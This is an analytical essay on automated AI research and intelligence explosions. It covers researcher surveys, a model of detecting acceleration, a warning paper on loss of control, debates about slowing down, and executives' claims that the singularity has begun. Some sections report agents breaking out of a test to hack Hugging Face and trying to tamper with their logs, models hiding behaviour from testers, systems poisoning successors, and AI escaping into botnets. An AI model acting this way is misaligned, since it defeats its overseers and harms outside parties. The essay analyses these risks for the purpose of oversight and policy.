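Half of the researchers thought the argument was probably wrong, and fewer than a third thought it was probably right. But the question set such a high bar that even someone who expected AI to make progress five times as fast should have answered "unlikely". The researchers also answered years before language models could write useful code.

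### What 25 researchers expected, and why

Surveys like these record people's estimates but seldom their reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers for their reasons in 40- to 60-minute interviews in August and September 2025. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 accepted. Seven of the 25 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, four had left such a company, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere.

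The participants largely agreed about the next few years. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps people program, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and eventually runs the whole project. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mostly because it would speed up all the other risks.

The participants disagreed about what would follow. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but sixteen raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily produce many ideas but would struggle to tell which were good.

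Most people at the leading companies saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changes the field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance.

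Both groups had explanations for the difference. Company researchers said they discussed these scenarios regularly, with their managers' encouragement, and had seen earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be false. Academics said their culture rewards criticism, and that someone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks "being a bit of a crackpot" in colleagues' eyes. Participants also pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. Company staff therefore have better evidence than academics and stronger motives to read it optimistically. Interviews can't show how much each of these factors contributes to the difference.

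One scientist at a leading company defended the word "singularity" in Vinge's sense, saying "I view it as an event horizon." The scientist was still willing to plan up to that point. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every four months, and five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours, a full working week, in spring 2027, counting from the interviews. Other participants suggested different signs to watch for. A professor named 10,000 lines of generated code without mistakes, and a researcher at a non-profit named an AI system that trains a smaller model almost entirely by itself.

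Outsiders might not see these signs. Field and colleagues write in their summary that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use. Their detailed results are more mixed. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such systems internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action. Those who expected secrecy said that selling the systems would help competitors and use up scarce chips. The main counterargument was that AI companies need revenue to keep their investors.

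The study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Ten participants came through recommendations and personal contacts, including some from a training programme in AI safety, so people who worry about these risks may be over-represented. The definitions were also loose. The interviewers defined an AI system for automating research as one that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing a leading model, a standard that a good coding assistant might already meet. They described an intelligence explosion as producing exponential growth, but AI capability can grow exponentially without any increase in its percentage growth rate.

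### How long before acceleration shows

A time horizon that doubles every four months is growing exponentially at a steady rate. In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time would shrink. Li and colleagues calculate how long an observer would have to watch to tell the two apart under the most favorable conditions.

In the model, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies capability by the same factor. The average wait between improvements stays the same if progress is steady, and shrinks by a fixed proportion after each improvement if progress is accelerating. An observer knows the average wait at the start and the proportion by which acceleration would shorten it, and sees every improvement as it arrives. After a set number of improvements, the observer must decide whether progress is steady or accelerating, with no more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong in either case.

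An illustrative calculation sets λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01 in the standard model of research, which makes the speed of progress proportional to capability raised to the power 1 + λ − β, or 1.39. It starts with a doubling time of about four and a half months, and each improvement is assumed to be a full doubling. If progress is accelerating, the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average and the second 3.4. But individual waits vary widely. Even if progress were steady, with an average wait of 4.5 months, about 53 percent of waits would be shorter than 3.4 months. A quick second doubling is therefore almost no evidence of acceleration. An observer needs nine doublings to tell whether progress is accelerating, and by then it is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

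| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left before the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | about 8 days |

Acceleration shows up sooner when progress comes in small steps. The paper proves that, for small steps, the number of improvements needed is proportional to

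ℓ^(−2/3)

where ℓ is the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. If the steps are one-eighth as large, the observer needs four times as many of them. But they also arrive about eight times as often, so the decision comes in roughly half the time.

Real observers would need longer. They don't know the normal rate of progress exactly, and the calculation suggests that this alone would require about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues haven't proved that figure. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations could rule it out. The test also assumes that acceleration starts on the first day of the record, whereas a real observer would have to notice a change partway through. People outside an AI company see a new model every few months rather than each improvement, and the benchmark scores are uncertain. Even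 METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only place the company's speed-up between 1.5 and 2.8 times.

A company's researchers can see many of the small improvements that go into a model, so they may recognise acceleration before the public does. The table doesn't show how much sooner, because its rows differ in the size of the steps in which progress actually comes, not in how closely people can observe the same progress.

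The observer still could not predict the date just from knowing that progress is accelerating. In the example with doublings, the time left averages 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 5 percent chance that it is less than 2.1 times and a 5 percent chance that it is more than 7.1 times. These proportions stay the same however close the process gets to infinity, so the uncertainty shrinks from months to days only because the time left shrinks too.

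The infinity would not actually occur, because any fixed delay in putting improvements to use prevents it. The months in the table are better read as the time left to prepare before progress becomes extremely fast. Suppose a government needs twelve months to put a safeguard in place and wants a 95 percent chance of finishing in time. In the example with doublings, it would have to start while the average doubling took at least 5.6 months. The average doubling already takes only 4.5 months when the example begins, so a government that started on the first day would have only an 86 percent chance, and one that waited for the test to detect acceleration would almost certainly be too late.

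## Whether people could keep control

People can lose control of AI even if every system does what its owner wants. This could happen if AI transforms an industry in six months and a government needs twelve to put a safeguard in place. Suppose thousands of firms hand their office work to AI systems within a year. Each firm controls its own systems, but nobody has decided what should happen to the workers they replace, and most of the jobs may be gone before any parliament votes on the issue.

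People could also lose control of the AI systems themselves. A system might act against its operators' intentions, and they might be unable to stop or correct it. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, lists an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous AI separately from large-scale social harms and malicious uses.

People could lose control because AI systems disobey them or because change comes too fast for institutions to handle, and solving one problem may not solve the other. Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would not by itself solve the problem of speed. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that aligned AI is only part of being prepared. Similarly, a parliament that passed laws within a day would not make a disobedient system obey just by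 acting faster.

Many AI researchers take the worst outcomes seriously. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the median respondent in the large survey of AI authors put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording. The percentages show that the worry is common among specialists. But respondents' dates for full automation shifted by decades with the wording of the question, so the percentages are poor evidence of how large the risk is.

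### A warning from 22 researchers

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine what an intelligence explosion would do to both kinds of control. They argue that AI is on course to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. If that sets off an explosion, years of progress could take months or less. The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they wrote in a personal capacity and that the paper comes from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy.

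They describe three risks:

- AI capability grows faster than society can steer it or adapt to it.
- People lose oversight of AI systems, and then control of them.
- The checks that stop any one group from taking too much power wear away.

In the third case, the AI may be perfectly obedient, but only a few people give it orders, so everyone else has lost control.

The group calls the evidence for an explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed, and accepts that the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough to start one. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give people more time. Even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much.

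### What speed does to testing and oversight

Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated research could speed up progress tenfold within about a year and a half, if nothing else slowed it down. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. A tenfold speedup is far more than the rough doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic.

The table shows what each pace would mean, assuming a thorough safety test takes five weeks and the leading company starts three months ahead of a rival that stays at the old pace. It measures progress by how long that progress would have taken at the old pace.

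| Leader's pace | Progress during the test | Leader's advantage three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 5 weeks | 3 months |
| Twice as fast | 10 weeks | 6 months |
| Ten times as fast | 50 weeks | 30 months |

In the last row, by the time the testers report, the company has made almost a year's progress beyond the model it tested. It could wait for their results before continuing, but it would give up much of the speed gained from automation, and a competitor might not wait.

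Testing one model is also less informative about the next when the two are very different. Suppose AI systems learn to recognise when someone is testing them, badly at first and then well. If a company builds ten models that each differ only slightly from the last, its testers will probably catch one that hides its behaviour clumsily and learn what to look for. If the company jumps straight from the first model to the tenth, both may pass the tests, the first because it has nothing to hide and the tenth because it hides everything.

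People would also see a smaller share of the work. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run if expert-level systems cost no more to run than current ones. The company can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a research task that would take a person a day. These figures give 20 million AI researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way. If the company had 5,000 human researchers, each would be responsible for 4,000 AI researchers and would need about 67 hours to give each of them one minute of attention.

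The human researchers could have other AI systems do the checking. Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and that recent models have become harder to oversee. People who stop doing the research may also lose the skill to spot mistakes in it.

A fault could then pass from one model to its successors. If an AI system designs the practice tasks for the next model and accepts answers that merely look right, the next model learns to produce such answers and may pass the fault on. Chan and colleagues also raise the possibility that a system with goals of its own would deliberately "poison" its successors.

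Suppose each new generation of an AI system has a 2 percent chance of picking up a serious fault that reviewers miss. A company that trains two generations a year has about a 4 percent chance of acquiring such a fault within the year, while one that trains twenty has a 33 percent chance. The slower company would run the same total risk over twenty generations, but those would take ten years, giving it far longer to find and remove any fault.

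### What speed does to everyone else

AI can help defenders as well as attackers. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an essay in Persuasion, rejects the idea of AI escaping human control, and points out that a system able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, or a universal vaccine. Banning the system would mean losing these possible vaccines along with the threat.

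Chan and colleagues argue that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines and still leave defenders further behind. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient after another. The researchers expect defenders to keep up more easily in computer security, where AI can find and repair weaknesses as quickly as it can exploit them. Even there, an organisation may take weeks to install a repair.

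Speed could also give one company or government a lead that no one else can close. Officials, courts, rival firms and foreign powers restrain one another, but only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyber warfare, and that rivals who expect this might attack first. Within a country, a leader now needs the cooperation of many officials and soldiers to seize power, but would need far fewer of them if AI did their jobs.

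Copying limits how far ahead a leading AI developer can get. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is small at today's pace, but if progress were ten times faster, four months would bring more than three years of progress at today's pace.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI had about 1,200 AI agents work separately on tests of their cybersecurity skills. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

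This is good evidence that current agents can ignore the limits on a task while pursuing it, and that many copies can go wrong together. It happened at OpenAI, a company with a great deal of experience in testing AI. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports similar trouble at Google, whose Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a test, although Google says the model stopped each time it recognised that the systems were real.

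The incident isn't evidence of runaway self-improvement, because the agents were working on a security test and didn't train a better model, let alone one that then trained another. A system could be disobedient without improving itself, or the reverse. The two together would be much more dangerous, because a company might then hand its research to agents that ignore its instructions.

### Could people switch the systems off?

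People can turn off the computers that AI runs on, which is a good reason to think they could keep control of a training run in one company's data centre. OpenAI's pause in September showed that a developer can stop at least some of its work when it decides to.

But the operators first have to notice that something is wrong. The agents in July tried to alter their own records, and a fault inherited from an earlier model might have no visible effect for months.

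The operators must also be able to reach every copy of a system. Chan and colleagues think more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that are hard to contain. Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness*, a commentary hostile to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports his warning that within six to twelve months such systems might take over much of the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do billions of dollars of damage. Nobody has seen this happen. A leading model needs many specialised chips, which should make it hard to hide, but smaller models keep getting better.

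Even an operator who knows about the problem and can turn the AI off may not want to. Suppose a bank relies on AI to check every payment for fraud, and three years ago it dismissed the staff who used to do this. If the bank turns the system off, it must either stop taking payments or let fraud through. An AI company may hesitate because pausing could let a rival overtake it. If it is three months ahead and pauses for four, it will be a month behind when it resumes.

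Switching off would still be possible. After an obvious catastrophe, most operators would probably accept the disruption. But a shutdown works best early, when the evidence is still ambiguous and the disruption looks hardest to justify. Being able to stop only the dangerous part would help. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research jobs, which would leave the bank's fraud checks running.

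This is one of many measures they want governments to prepare now. They first want companies to report standard figures on how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and who oversees the work. Outside inspectors could test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company, as inspectors do in the nuclear industry. Governments could also limit how much capability may rise in a given period, require the riskiest tests to be run on isolated networks, and negotiate international agreements that each side can verify. Other proposals, such as emergency plans and better medicines against engineered viruses, are meant to help society adapt.

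The proposals on reporting are the easiest to defend, because they would be useful even without an intelligence explosion. The proposals that give governments power over research are riskier. Chan and colleagues admit that a government could abuse that power by slowing down every company except its favourite.

### Attempts to slow down

Employees of AI companies made a related demand in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to a guest post on Noahpinion, they claim that leading companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that the right response is to create the option of slowing down.

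The first claim is the weakest, since METR found that AI at Anthropic still works mainly as an assistant. But the third claim doesn't depend much on the first. An agreement that countries can verify may take years to negotiate, so people who wait for proof of full automation will start too late.

Amodei went further on 12 September 2026 in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that the industry must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and gave the Hugging Face attack and recursive self-improvement as his reasons. His plan has three steps:

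1. AI companies let outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, work inside them, check that they keep their safety promises and report any breach.
2. Democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google soon expressed support. Amodei also insisted that pacing doesn't mean stopping. Three days after the essay, he said at a conference in San Francisco that the AI now in use delivers only 5 to 10 percent of its potential value (정, 2026, *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*). If he is right, companies could go on finding uses and customers for existing models for years while they develop new ones more slowly, so a slowdown would cost them much less than a shutdown.

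His own company, Anthropic, was speeding up at the time, and ETV Bharat reported in early November that it was preparing what could be the largest stock-market launch ever. Critics can call this hypocrisy, but a company that thinks a slowdown works only if its competitors join in would also be expected to act this way. The public can't easily tell which explanation is right, and the embedded evaluators would help.

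The pauses so far have been small by comparison. Even if Anthropic made no progress during its planned six-week delay, working at 1.9 times its old pace for the rest of the year would give it about 1.7 years' worth of progress at the old pace. OpenAI's pause covered its most capable models and interrupted its work more, but each company set its own terms and can end its pause when it likes.

### The case against slowing down

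Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the idea. "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," he told CBS News in September, adding that Nvidia would never ship a product before it was ready. At the San Francisco conference, he had said that safety was the top priority, but that it was an engineering problem companies could solve with enough testing and without new laws. He said they needn't release a product if they couldn't show it was safe.

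This works for most products, including Nvidia's chips. It doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were running inside OpenAI and did damage without any customer buying anything. If AI companies use their most capable systems on their own research first, the danger may come before there is a product to withhold.

Huang also sells chips, which would be less urgent to buy in a slowdown, although this financial interest doesn't make him wrong. His position has hardened. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that in August he said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. A month later he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Someone who agrees that this risk is tiny could still worry about other harms, such as hacked hospitals, or about the risk after 2030.

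President Donald Trump objects to slowing AI development mainly because of competition. TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı* reports that he called fears of AI getting out of control part of a conspiracy and argued that slowing down would give China the advantage. His administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

The concern about China is more serious, and Amodei shares it. If the United States halved its pace and China didn't, China would catch up, and the most capable systems might end up with developers the United States can't regulate. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against building the means to verify a joint slowdown, which both sides would need before they could safely agree to one.

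Some politicians want to go well beyond pacing. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban work on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

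The historian Timothy Garton Ash doubts that governments will act together in time. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026), he cites a paper from the think tank Chatham House which argues that only a major crisis will bring about global coordination on AI. He thinks even that is too optimistic, because countries might fail to cooperate after a disaster too.

### Is the explosion the wrong thing to argue about?

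In November 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith argued on his blog, Noahpinion, that much of this debate is irrelevant because slowing AI progress would only delay an intelligence explosion, if one is possible. Halving the rate of progress might move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could bring one about. He quotes Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that the competitive advantage of advances in automation is so great that banning them merely ensures "that someone else will get them first".

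Smith also does not expect alignment research to help once an intelligence explosion starts, because human researchers would immediately fall behind and the AI would make the decisions about its own alignment.

Smith underestimates the value of two extra years, in which a government that needs twelve months to put a safeguard in place could finish with a year to spare. He also assumes that the limits apply only until the explosion begins. Ord mentions restrictions that would apply while AI was improving itself, such as a cap on how much capability may rise in a month, or a compulsory pause whenever AI reaches a certain level. If governments could enforce such a cap, the feedback loop might never get out of control. They may well be unable to, but that depends on how well they can monitor chips and companies, which can't be inferred from Smith's dates.

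His other argument is harder to answer. He points out that nobody counts AI's rapid progress in mathematics since 2023 as an intelligence explosion. If steady progress continues, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years even without one. The effects could still be abrupt, because firms tend to adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough to pay for itself, as factories did with electricity. And an AI that can help someone design a virus is dangerous however long it took to develop that ability.

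People can have a reason to slow down AI development even if they don't believe in an intelligence explosion. Smith accepts that pacing might let alignment research catch up if progress stays steady. Nobody knows yet whether progress will be steady or explosive, but many of the preparations are the same. For example, governments would want a stockpile of medicines against engineered viruses whether AI became dangerous suddenly or gradually, and building one would take years.

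## Public claims that the singularity has begun

Several people who run AI companies have been saying since early 2025 that the singularity is already here, though they don't always mean the same thing by it.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) quotes two early claims. On 23 February 2025, Musk said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." That June, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman's line comes from his blog post "The Gentle Singularity". In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) says the post describes a gradual change in which people come to treat each new AI ability as routine.

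Musk and Altman both borrowed Vinge's black hole metaphor but used a different feature of it. Vinge meant that we can't predict what follows the singularity, just as an outside observer can't see past the event horizon. Musk and Altman seem to have meant that nobody who crosses the horizon can come back, but a change can be irreversible and still be predictable.

The claims became more frequent in 2026. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Musk had been arguing since January that the singularity had arrived. In May, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, said at a company conference that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity". His was the most cautious of these statements, since it implied that the singularity was still ahead.

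In July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Musk replied to a post about recent AI advances with "We are in the Singularity." On the *Relentless* podcast, published on 25 July, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added, "This is the moment." He expected the result to be "hugely positive".

In October, Google's leaders talked about recursive self-improvement (RSI) rather than the singularity. Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Later that month the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview reported in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI." Both men described AI and human researchers building the next model together, but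 Brin was talking about the start of the process and Pichai about the end. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis at DeepMind, credited self-improvement with the recent leap in Google's models and said people would continue to oversee it, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

The boldest claims came after an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November that he had found with Claude. Two days later, Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", and Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "Superintelligence is arriving." El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) takes its headline from Musk's post.

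The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knows, none of the executives who use the word "singularity" has defined it. The meanings in this table are therefore inferred from what each speaker said and when, and the tests are suggestions.

| Date | Speaker | Words | Likely sense | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
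| 23 February 2025 | Musk | "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." | A threshold with no way back | People halt or reverse AI development |
| June 2025 | Altman | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." | A gradual process that nobody can now undo | Progress levels off for years with nobody holding it back |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | "standing in the foothills of the singularity" | The approach to a later event | AI stays below human level at most work for decades |
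| July 2026, and in similar terms since January | Musk | "We are in the Singularity." | Rapid progress, with AI superhuman at many things | AI turns out to be improving no faster than ten years earlier |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity." | A period now under way | Science and the economy change no faster in 2030 than in 2020 |
| October 2026 | Brin | "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" | Good's loop with people in it | Teams using AI build new models no faster than teams without it |
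| October 2026 | Pichai | "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI." | Good's loop without people | Within months, an AI builds a better successor by itself |
| 22 November 2026 | Musk | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived." | Superintelligence exists | Experts still beat the best AI in many intellectual fields |
| 22 November 2026 | Wang | "Superintelligence is arriving." | Superintelligence soon, and Good's loop with it | Years later, AI companies still need people to direct research |

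### How the meaning moved

An event horizon is a boundary that a person either has or hasn't crossed, but by July 2026 the singularity had become something that people could be "in" for years. Altman's account also leaves out the loss of control. As Quiroz-Gutierrez describes his view, the change can get under way without anyone giving up control and without everyday life looking any different. If the singularity means change too fast to predict or control, he is not describing a singularity, or at most he is describing its early stages.

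The claims also shifted from the future tense to the present. Musk had promised AGI by 2025, a forecast that Marcus counts among Musk's failures. A claim that the singularity has already begun sets no deadline, so a missed date can't prove it wrong.

The shift has gone in more than one direction. Wang wrote of a threshold still ahead and warned that people might lose control of what lies beyond it, which is much closer to Vinge's idea. Amodei, according to Axios, avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential", which describes a kind of growth that other people can check.

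News reports added definitions of their own. Four outlets explained Altman's sentence to their readers in four ways:

- Quiroz-Gutierrez called the singularity the threshold at which AI surpasses humans.
- Axios called it the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution.
- The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* described a point at which humankind can't keep up with how quickly AI improves itself.
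- Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* described a threshold beyond which people can't predict the technology's progress.

Whether Altman is right depends almost entirely on the definition used. If METR is right that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, AI has begun to accelerate its own development, and Altman has a good case on the Axios definition. On the first definition, he is right about some tasks and wrong about others. The other two definitions require more than anyone has shown. Researchers still follow how fast AI is improving, although they were badly wrong about the Riemann hypothesis.

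### Why "we are in it" is hard to refute

A claim that the singularity has begun is harder to disprove than a prediction that it will come by 2030, because it sets no deadline. If people agree on what would count as the singularity, the prediction can be checked on 1 January 2031. Someone who says it has already begun can treat each new thing AI does as a further sign and, if ordinary life carries on as before, reply that the change is gentle or at an early stage.

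There is no agreed test for the claim "We are in the singularity." A claim about the present is in principle easier to check than a forecast, since nobody has to wait, but it still needs a test. For example, people can check "The country is in recession" against a common rule that output must have fallen for two quarters in a row.

The impression of living at a turning point is poor evidence as well. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind. If the number of problems that AI has solved doubles every year, next year will bring as many solutions as all previous years combined, whether the total so far is ten or a million. A person can therefore sincerely feel every year that everything is about to change, even though the rate of doubling stays the same.

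Seth's conclusion that people will recognise the singularity only in hindsight seems too strong. Exponential growth feels equally steep at every point, but in an intelligence explosion the doubling time would shrink, and a patient observer with good data could detect that before the explosion ended.

Nick Bostrom offers another reason why people might not notice the singularity beginning. In remarks quoted by The Week, he compared it to falling into a black hole, where "everything still seems the same as before" as a person crosses the event horizon. The physics is correct if the black hole is large. If the comparison holds, the fact that life looks normal doesn't refute Altman's claim, but what people see around them can't support it either. Altman would need other evidence, such as measurements of the loop in AI research.

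### The rebuttals

Marcus went through the available definitions after Altman's podcast and found that none of them fits:

- If technology has grown beyond human control, people should be unable to switch it off. He says they can, and mostly don't because of greed. People at OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and left off ordinary safeguards.
- If people are to merge with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil expects, they plainly haven't yet.
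- If nobody can see into the future any more, he doubts that this point has come either.
- If a machine must far surpass everyone at everything, as Good required, he finds the idea "laughable". He lists ten expert-level tasks from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and by his count AI could do two at most.

The tasks include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, drafting legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Mathematics has no Nobel prize, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a discovery of that rank. He might therefore have to add one to his count, which dates from the summer, though most of the tasks would remain undone.

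This argument is effective against anyone who uses "singularity" as Good, Vinge or Kurzweil did. But the year before, Altman had described a gradual change in which people keep control, which none of the four definitions covers. The argument therefore shows that he uses the word for something much milder than its usual meaning, but doesn't settle whether that milder change is happening. Marcus's one piece of evidence on that question is that firms that boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly hired people again. This counts against a transformation of office work, though research inside AI companies could still speed up. Marcus finds Hassabis's "foothills" a "safer" description, and doesn't expect a singularity this decade.

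The Hugging Face attack drew two narrower replies. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would need an AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. These agents, he said, were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, blamed incompetent security and told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint. Both are right that the attack is not evidence of runaway self-improvement. But Crowcroft's comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a flint axe could never take over designing axes.

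Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) of the University of Sydney point out in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that once a developer has trained a language model, its parameters stay fixed while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Making a smarter model takes another training run, which people start and supply with data and chips.

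The facts are right, but the first part of the argument doesn't address Good's loop, which requires a machine to design a better machine, not to change itself. A model with fixed parameters can write code and practice problems for its successor, and Riemer and Peter accept that models already do some of this. Their better point is that people still start and direct every round.

They also deny that AI could "surpass" people, because there is no "single ladder" that humans and machines both climb. If so, saying that AI falls short of human intelligence makes no more sense than saying that AI exceeds it, and their second reason for rejecting Altman's claim also fails. Comparing the two task by task would avoid this problem. They say the term has "a precise meaning", taken from Vinge, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, improves itself, and sets off an acceleration beyond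 prediction or control. Vinge's essay used the term more loosely, since it also allowed for people with enhanced brains, and Altman uses it more loosely still.

Andreas Dengel, a director of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes a similar argument in *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*. He says that humans "remain the innovation engine" because they build better AI, which then helps them build the next generation. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant. But research done this way can move at very different speeds. If AI has helped to double the pace at Anthropic, something has changed even though people are still in charge. Dengel defines the singularity as a point at which AI in effect programs itself and people can't keep track. He is clearly right by that standard,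 but someone who uses the word to mean only that progress has sped up could accept everything he says.

He also lists abilities that current AI lacks, including learning continuously and keeping what it has learned. Bostrom agrees, comparing today's AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". But Bostrom also sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, so the missing abilities alone don't settle whether the singularity has begun.

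Klainerman compares the problem to making life in a laboratory. Chemists have produced many of the components of a cell, but they are far from getting them to sustain one another, and reactions that work separately can interfere with each other when combined. He argues that AI that improves particular pieces of AI under human direction is similarly far from a process that sustains itself. The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that separate successes will combine into such a process, but it is weaker in one respect. Chemists trying to build a cell from scratch have no working version to start from, while AI research is already a working process run by people, and AI can take over one part at a time as the rest continues.

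Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk's November post about superintelligence that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He pointed out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of data. He added that robots cannot do what an 8-year-old does without training.

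One reader fairly objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. Even counting every waking hour, that is about 100,000 hours, and the figure LeCun gives for the machines is at least ten thousand times larger. Another reader said that driverless taxis already outperform people. That may be true on the routes they serve, but LeCun was asking for a car that can drive anywhere.

His argument works well against the definition used by his former employer. Outlook India quotes Mark Zuckerberg as calling superintelligence "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". If superintelligence instead means exceeding the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, driving and housework hardly count, though the ability to learn quickly from little experience surely does. The argument has almost no bearing on Good's loop, which requires an AI to do research but not to drive.

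### What Claude and Alpöge proved

The result that set off the November claims is easy to confuse with an earlier one. Both concern the zeta function, a formula that Bernhard Riemann connected in 1859 with how prime numbers are distributed. He proposed that every zero of the function, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers, has a real part of exactly ½. This would mean that the remaining zeros all lie on one line, but nobody had proved it.

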